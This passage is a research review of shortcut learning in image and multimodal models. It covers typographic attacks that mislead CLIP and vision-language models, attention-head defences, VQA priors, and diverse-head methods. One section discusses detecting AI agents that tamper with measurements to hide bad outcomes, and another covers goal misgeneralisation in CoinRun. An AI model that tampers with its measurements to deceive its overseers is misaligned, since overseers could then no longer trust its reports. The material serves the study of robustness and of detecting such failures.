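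*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) showed that text in an image can mislead CLIP, which researchers call a typographic attack. CLIP gave a plain apple an 86% probability of being a Granny Smith. When the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on it, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7%. A word can mislead CLIP even if it has never appeared on that kind of object, unlike the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, which became a shortcut only because the source data linked it to one class.

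### How often does a written word change the answer?

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stands next to a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. They made a control version of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's colour. Each model chose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

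| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The paired photographs are strong evidence that the word caused the errors. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, with no clear relation to model size. The last six rows are large vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Newer versions have replaced several of them, so the scores don't show how current products perform.

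Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row. The larger one still named the object 85% of the time, so the encoder's output must retain much of the information about the object even when CLIP's own answer matches the word. A better language model can recover that information. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one did not clearly improve results in a preliminary test.

Training data matter too. With the word visible, a ViT-B/16 scored 88.7% when trained on a large unfiltered web collection, but 71.2% when trained on a collection containing only image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that this filter gave the model CLIP's weakness. That is plausible, because CLIP would rate an image that shows the caption's words highly.

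### Switching off the attention heads that read

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer layer that determines which parts of the image to draw information from. Unlike the output heads of DivDis or ACE, it makes no prediction of its own. A vision transformer has many attention heads in every layer. In CLIP, they feed a "class token", a slot that collects a summary of the whole image.

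Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found that information about a written word appears in the class token abruptly, in the second half of the layers, while information about the object builds up gradually. Their defence removes the attention heads that supply the word:

1. Add text to a known area of 10,000 photographs, and measure what share of each attention head's attention to the image falls on that area.
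2. Rank the attention heads by this share.
3. Going down the ranking, stop each attention head from writing to the class token, and keep it off if accuracy on images with misleading words improves.
4. Stop before accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten attention heads in a row have brought no improvement.

This switched off at most 10.1% of the attention heads and needed no retraining. The researchers also varied the selected heads' attention to the image. Increasing it strengthened the effect of the misleading words and reducing it weakened the effect, which supports a causal role for these heads.

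In a skin-lesion classifier, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and the defence recovered up to 19.3%. Losing the ability to read text does little harm in this model, because classifying lesions rarely requires it.

Finding the attention heads this way requires labelled images, but Liu, Ye and colleagues find them without labels (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, 2026). They break each attention head's output into many simple patterns and collect the images that activate each pattern most. If those images show similar objects, the attention head probably responds to objects. If the images have little in common except text, it probably responds to text. A gated version of the method suppresses an attention head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images.

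The table gives average accuracy on objects for five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, an older method, adds a trained token to the class captions. The last three columns give accuracy on collections of images with misleading words.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
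| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Label-free selection | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Label-free selection, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The differences on PAINT mean little because it has only 110 images. Gating reduced protection against shortcuts somewhat but nearly eliminated the performance drop on ordinary images. On the largest model, that drop shrank from about three points to 0.4.

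These attention heads seem to respond to the presence of writing rather than its meaning. On the smallest model, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of attention heads as real words. Wang and Ma (2025) examine this distinction directly in *Textural or Textual*, using synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning.

### When the model needs to read

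The same approach helps large vision-language models much less. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) altered text-reading attention heads in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy on questions about objects in pictures with misleading words rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 percentage points. The gains on CLIP models ranged from 7.7 to 36.1 points.

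Hufe and colleagues had anticipated a difficulty with many larger models. Their defence protects only the class token, but these models also use the outputs for individual image patches, which still contain the text. This can't fully explain the 2026 result, because that experiment removed the selected attention heads' output from every patch. The researchers may have selected the wrong heads, since these models often have no class token and they used the top-left patch instead.

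Removing a model's ability to read would also be a poor solution if the model has to interpret road signs. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of questions about both the objects and the text in the same photographs, with and without an added misleading word. They fine-tuned one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B only on object questions about photographs with a misleading word, and another on a mixture that also included reading questions.

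| Fine-tuning | Objects, no added word | Objects, misleading word | Reading, no added word | Reading, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Object questions only | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Object and reading questions | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Training on object questions alone taught the model to ignore text, which made it much worse at reading. Training on the mixture avoided this. However, the object scores may overstate how well both versions recognize objects. The scores are higher with a misleading word in the image than without one, and that word is always one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The models may have learned to rule out whichever option is written in the image, which would be a new shortcut.

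An alternative is to instruct the image encoder on what to look for. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), a sticker naming the wrong class reduced baseline models' accuracy on ImageNet to 48.31%. An instruction to ignore text made the paper's encoder more robust.

### When the question gives the answer away

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found that the wording of a question strongly predicted some answers in the first large dataset for this task (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016). "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. A model that has learned these answer frequencies is said to have a language prior.

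Ordinary test questions have the same common answers as the training questions, so they don't reveal whether a model relies on those answers instead of the image. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the existing questions into VQA-CP (CP for "changing priors"), in which each type of question has different common answers in training and testing. For example, the most common answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

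RUBi, by Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), adds a branch during training that receives only the question. For each possible answer, this branch produces a number between 0 and 1, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss. The branch also has its own loss, so it learns the prior well. At test time, RUBi uses only the main model.

If the question is "What colour is the banana?", an untrained main model might give "yellow" and "green" a score of 3 each. If the branch gives 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "green", multiplying the scores by these values gives 2.7 and 0.3, and the probability of "yellow" becomes 92%. The loss is then 0.09 for a yellow banana and 2.49 for a green one, compared with 0.69 for either without the branch, so training concentrates on the green banana, where the prior is wrong.

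Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) proposed a related method, learned-mixin, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a model that sees only the biased cue, here the type of question, and then fix it. While the main model trains, they combine the two sets of probabilities:

combined(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g

For each answer a, p is the main model's probability and b is the biased model's. The main model learns the exponent g for each example, which sets how much the prior b counts. If g is 0, the prior has no effect.

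Suppose that 90 of 100 training bananas are yellow, that b gives "yellow" 90%, and that g is 1. A main model that gives both colours 50% then produces a combined probability of 90% for "yellow". With the cross-entropy loss, each picture pushes the main model's scores towards the right answer in proportion to the probability still missing from that answer:

| | Push from each yellow banana | Push from each green banana | Total push towards "yellow" |
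|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40 |
| With the biased model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 0 |

Without the biased model, training pushes the main model to answer "yellow" whatever the picture shows. Adding the biased model makes these pushes cancel out, so the main model can lower the loss only by using the picture. Unlike the dependence penalties used when shortcut labels are available, neither method tries to remove the shortcut from the features.

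RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%, but lowered it from 63.1% to 61.2% on the ordinary dataset, where the prior still helps. Learned-mixin gained about 12 points on VQA-CP, reaching roughly 52%, with an extra penalty that stops the main model from setting g close to zero.

### Did the models learn to look?

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues dispute what such gains mean. The common answers in VQA-CP's training data tend to be rare in its test data, so a model can score well by favoring answers that were rare in training. If 80% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes" and 80% of the test answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 80% without using the image. The researchers showed that even a method that generates answers at random could beat the best published results on some types of question.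 They also found that developers had used the test set to choose between versions of their models.

The banana example shows how learned-mixin could reverse a prior by accident. With g = 2, the biased model favours "yellow" by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. To bring the combined probability back to the correct 90%, a main model that ignores the picture must favour "green" by 9 to 1. That preference remains once the biased model is removed, so the main model would score well on a test in which most bananas are green and badly on other tests. The extra penalty encourages larger values of g, so part of its benefit may have come from this effect.

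A fairer test would also run the same model, without retraining, on data with the original frequencies. A model that uses the picture should do well on both sets of data, while a model that has reversed the prior should do well on only one.

### Memes that need both inputs

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), Kiela, Firooz and colleagues built a dataset of about 10,000 memes, many of them in pairs. For a hateful meme, they looked for a replacement picture or caption that made the meme harmless, while keeping the other part the same.

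The intended rule depends on the image and text together. In a mild example from the paper, the caption "love the way you smell today" is an insult next to a skunk but not next to roses. A classifier that uses only the caption gives both memes the same label, so it gets exactly one right. The same holds for an image-only classifier when two memes share a picture.

Not every meme has such a partner, so a text-only model still reached 59.2% accuracy. An image-only model scored 52.0%, the best model with both inputs 64.7%, and people 84.7%. The small lead of the models with both inputs suggests that they did not reliably combine image and text.

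### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Large vision-language models learn from so much data that nobody can list the correlations in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
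3. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

Step 4 is a useful but noisy check on the explanation in step 2. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would show a gap of that size by chance in 13% of cases.

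| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

None of the 15 models tested beat guessing on the original photographs. GPT-4o scored very low partly because the set consists of examples it got wrong. The other models' scores are better evidence because they show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about chance.

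Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the cases and tested them on different ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, shortcut cases | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, shortcut cases | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

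Both models improved greatly on cues absent from their fine-tuning data, although each test set had only about 25 photographs. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and that the drop in performance on ordinary questions shows how much models normally depend on shortcuts.

The criticism of VQA-CP suggests another explanation. In every shortcut case, the most obvious answer is wrong, so a model could improve by learning to avoid obvious answers. This strategy would carry over to new cues, but it would also cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions should discourage it, and doing so recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

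### Teeth as a sign of happiness

Even a model that ignores any written words may not use the whole facial expression. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 photographs of faces, 500 for each of seven emotions. Teeth were visible in 378 of the happy faces but only 112 of the neutral ones.

Each model's score is its average accuracy over the seven emotions. The best model, identified as GPT-4o in the paper but as GPT-4o-mini in its appendix, scored 56% when teeth were visible and 45% when they were not. A network trained specifically on facial expressions also dropped, from 46% to 39%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible teeth, since faces with closed mouths may be harder to classify for other reasons.

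Stronger evidence comes from photographs in which the model reported teeth that were not there. It labelled most of these faces "happy", including every surprised one, and its accuracy averaged across emotions fell to 33%. It still labelled 61% of the photographs correctly, so many of them probably did show happy people with closed mouths. In those cases, the model may have inferred the teeth from the smile rather than the reverse.

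The same cue could affect a classifier trained on HappyFaces. A head that ignores the words HAPPY and SAD might detect teeth rather than expression, and it would still score as an expression head on the benchmark if most of the smiling faces showed teeth.

### Have disagreeing heads been tried?

No published work appears to test DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on a model that takes both images and text. RUBi and learned-mixin also train two predictors, but their developers decide in advance that the text-only one relies on the shortcut, so nobody has to choose between the predictors later.

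CLIP would be a natural place to start. Hufe and colleagues used a linear classifier on its final features to identify the word written in an image more than 99% of the time, and those features also describe the object. With two output heads on a fixed CLIP encoder, one might therefore learn the word and the other the object. Models that write free text are harder to adapt because the disagreement losses compare probabilities over a fixed list of labels. Multiple-choice questions would supply such a list. For Hateful Memes, a caption head and a picture head would not be enough, since the intended rule needs both inputs.

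## Do the methods help outside controlled image sets?

Most of the image sets discussed so far contain one known shortcut that matches every source label. In ordinary data, a shortcut usually has exceptions and may be unknown, and the task may not involve images.

### When the shortcut has exceptions

If the source data contain exceptions, DivDis has to compete with methods that train a single classifier to learn from them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, set out the steps of one such method, JTT:

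1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the source images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a final network on all the source images, repeating each collected image many times.

A network whose training stops early has mostly learned the shortcut, so the images it misclassifies include many exceptions to that shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the source images but 19.1% of the collected ones.

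The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy when tuned for the worst group and when tuned for average accuracy. Only tuning for the worst group requires validation images with a recorded shortcut value, such as the background. The DivDis scores come from Lee and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Tuned for worst group: Waterbirds | Tuned for worst group: CelebA | Tuned for average: Waterbirds | Tuned for average: CelebA |
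|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | not given | not given |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| Group DRO (shortcut labels in training) | 91.4% | 88.9% | not given | not given |

JTT depends on this information because its best settings look worse by average accuracy. On Waterbirds, they lowered it from 97.3% to 93.3%. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for average accuracy tends to select longer training and weaker regularisation. A first network trained that way may also fit the exceptions, so step 2 would no longer collect them.

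A small number of validation labels can be enough, but knowing which shortcut to label is harder than collecting the labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

The unlabelled data may explain part of DivDis's weakness on CelebA. In Waterbirds' validation images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, but blond men are rare throughout CelebA, so a head can misclassify nearly all of them without raising any of its losses much.

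JTT does poorly when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as in Waterbirds-CC. Lee and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy there at 26.5%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. When they added exceptions to the joined images of digits and vehicles, the older methods did as well as the newer ones.

### Adding a label for the background

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on ordinary Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images. If the second head classified backgrounds perfectly, it would get those bird labels wrong, so training it on bird labels pushes it away from classifying by background. To address this, they ran a second experiment in which they trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels.

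The number after ACE is its lower bound on the share of conflicting images.

| Method | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group | With background labels: birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
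| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 66.9% |
| ACE, 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 89.7% | 54.3% |
| ACE, 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 75.6% |

Background labels greatly improved DivDis's background head but did not improve its worst-group accuracy on birds. With these labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose by 29 points, probably because its first model learned the background cleanly, giving the second a clear rule to disagree with. Its worst-group accuracy was still no better than that of standard training without background labels.

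With bird labels alone, ACE's worst-group accuracy is 3.2 points higher than DivDis's, but that gap is well within DivDis's standard deviation of 8.1. ACE's advantage on backgrounds is much clearer.

DivDis scored at least 13 points lower here than in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but standard training also scored about 21 points lower than in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the gain over standard training was no smaller. D-BAT's results are harder to reconcile. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on birds, compared with 86.0% for standard training, while Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT made the average much worse. The standard deviation of 19.4 points in their D-BAT results suggests that some training runs failed almost completely.

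### Tumour images from an unseen hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, which a classifier must label as tumour or normal. The test images come from a hospital that supplied no source images. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so a classifier may rely on details that don't carry over to the test hospital, even though nobody added a shortcut deliberately.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Accuracy at the test hospital |
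|---|---|---|
| Standard training (Pagliardini and colleagues) | None | 80.3% |
| D-BAT | From the test hospital | 93.1% |
| D-BAT | From a different hospital | 88.8% |
| DivDis | From the official validation set | 90.4% |

DivDis scores 90.4% and D-BAT 88.8% when both use unlabelled validation images, which come from a different hospital than the test images. This difference of 1.6 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. D-BAT reaches 93.1%, 2.7 points above DivDis, when it uses unlabelled images from the test hospital, but the comparison on validation images is fairer because DivDis did not use images from the test hospital.

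The baseline is uncertain too. In their 2024 work on reweighting heads, Lee and colleagues list a published result of only 70.3% for standard training, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Subtracting one paper's baseline from another's score could therefore change the apparent gain by ten points. Among methods that also use unlabelled images, the strongest alternative to DivDis was NoisyStudent, a form of self-training, at 86.7%.

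Both methods appear to help on this dataset, but we can't tell from the scores which features the better classifiers used. If D-BAT's first model was right on 80.3% of the test images and its second on 93.1%, the two disagreed on only 13% to 27% of them. D-BAT was therefore useful even though the data were far from its ideal case, in which the first model is always wrong.

DivDis brought a smaller benefit on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many of the source images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier that relies on the tube would miss patients who have not yet received treatment. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC was 0.902 for patients with a drain, so the classifier still did much better when the treatment was visible.

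### Household objects in a new style

On Office-Home, Pagliardini and colleagues found almost no gain from D-BAT. With unlabelled photographs from the test set, its accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for standard training. With unlabelled artworks instead, both scored 51.7%. Averaging D-BAT's two models gave 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more than averaging two models trained the standard way.

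As in the tests by Benoit and colleagues, there was no known shortcut, so the second model had no single mistake to correct. The number of labels also matters. With two labels, disagreeing with a wrong answer always produces the right one. Office-Home has 65, so when the first model is wrong, only one of the 64 other answers is correct. When the first model is right, as it was for about half of the photographs, disagreeing always produces a wrong answer.

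### A game agent that runs past the coin

Shortcuts can also mislead agents, which are programs that learn to act by receiving rewards. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and receives a reward only for collecting a coin. If the coin is always at the right end during training, an agent that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin.

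*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers then placed the coin at random, agents often missed it and continued to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent still acts competently but pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied ACE to the problem:

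1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and recorded which situations earned a reward.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward.
3. ACE used both sets of recordings to produce two possible reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person could look at a high-scoring image for each function and choose the one that showed success.
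5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers then tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

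The first row shows that an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. Standard training raised that rate by only 3.6 points, which could come from avoiding monsters and lava. ACE with one human choice raised it by 16.2 points.

The ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels, which the standard agent did not, but its behaviour suggests that practice was not the only reason it did better. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, and the result comes from a single game tested by the method's developers.

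Developers who know about the shortcut have a simpler remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then varied the coin's position during training. Varying it within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level in later tests. Moving the coin corresponds to adding labelled conflicting images to a classifier's source data.

### Detecting tampered measurements

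Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a problem from AI oversight. A language model learns to predict measurements of what an AI agent has done. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted data, but in the untrusted data the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The real outcome is the intended feature, and a set of measurements that all look good is the shortcut.

About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, in which the measurements wrongly indicated a good outcome. The detector had to tell these from real positives. ACE and DivDis treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled, without using their measurements.

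Over eight training runs on each of two datasets, ACE did better than DivDis, and both did better than the simple baselines. The best existing method, which looks for evidence of tampering, had the highest AUC, at 0.985 on "Diamond in a Vault" and 0.961 on "Generated Stories". ACE came within about 0.01 of it on the first dataset but not on the second.

### Reward models for chatbots

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Reward models can also learn shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to longer or more flattering answers.

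Lee and colleagues' method, HyRe, attaches 100 heads to one reward model and gives more weight to those that agree with a few labelled comparisons. To help keep the heads different, it adds the output of a fixed random network to each head rather than using a disagreement loss. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 27 datasets of paired answers, for reward models with about two and eight billion parameters.

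| Weighting of the heads | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without extra heads | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| After 1 label per dataset | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| After 5 labels per dataset | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| After 10 labels per dataset | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, chosen with the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains are small. With one label per dataset, the smaller model did worse than the original. With five per dataset, or 135 labels across the 27 datasets, it matched the original. The last row suggests that the heads contain more useful variation than can be found with a few labels, but it exaggerates how much because its weights were fitted to the test answers.

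HyRe helped less with natural changes in data. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 71.5% with equal weights to 75.2%, a gain within the variation between runs. It brought no improvement on four other datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that reweighting works when people disagree about what the labels should mean, and that these datasets changed in ways none of the heads had captured.

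Other researchers have tried to remove the shortcut from a single reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests this by asking the model to pick the odd one out from lists of five foods. If four of the foods in every source list are fruits, the model can always succeed by choosing the one that is not a fruit. On lists of other foods, a model trained only on the source data often did no better than guessing. A model learned the intended rule when it was also trained to represent source lists and unlabelled target lists similarly.

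That result seems to conflict with Pagliardini and colleagues' finding that similar methods failed on images with a completely correlated shortcut. The results may differ because of how often each shortcut value occurs in the source and target sets. Fruits are common in the source lists and rare in the target lists, so making the two sets' features look alike removes information about fruit. In the joined images, 0s and 1s are equally common in both sets, so the features can keep the digit without making the sets look different.

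Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden variables generate each text, some intended and some spurious. They prove that, under their assumptions, a method can recover the intended variables from data without labels for the spurious ones, and they train the reward model on the recovered variables. This avoids choosing between heads, but it relies on the assumptions holding for real text.

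### Disagreement as a warning

Some later work trains models to disagree for purposes other than getting one of them to learn the intended feature. In the error estimates and shift tests that Marchant and colleagues analysed, the second model is used only to evaluate the first, not to classify data.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies the idea to remote-sensing images, such as satellite photographs. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. One loss trains all the heads to label the sharp images correctly, and a second trains them to disagree on the blurred ones. After training, disagreement among the heads indicates that an image is unfamiliar. Blurring doesn't put two cues in conflict, so this training doesn't specifically encourage a head to switch from a shortcut to the intended feature.

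Without such a loss, classifiers that share most of their weights may hardly differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a popular, efficient ensemble method in which each member slightly adjusts a set of shared weights. Four members trained on handwritten digits gave almost identical predictions, even on altered and unfamiliar images, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially.
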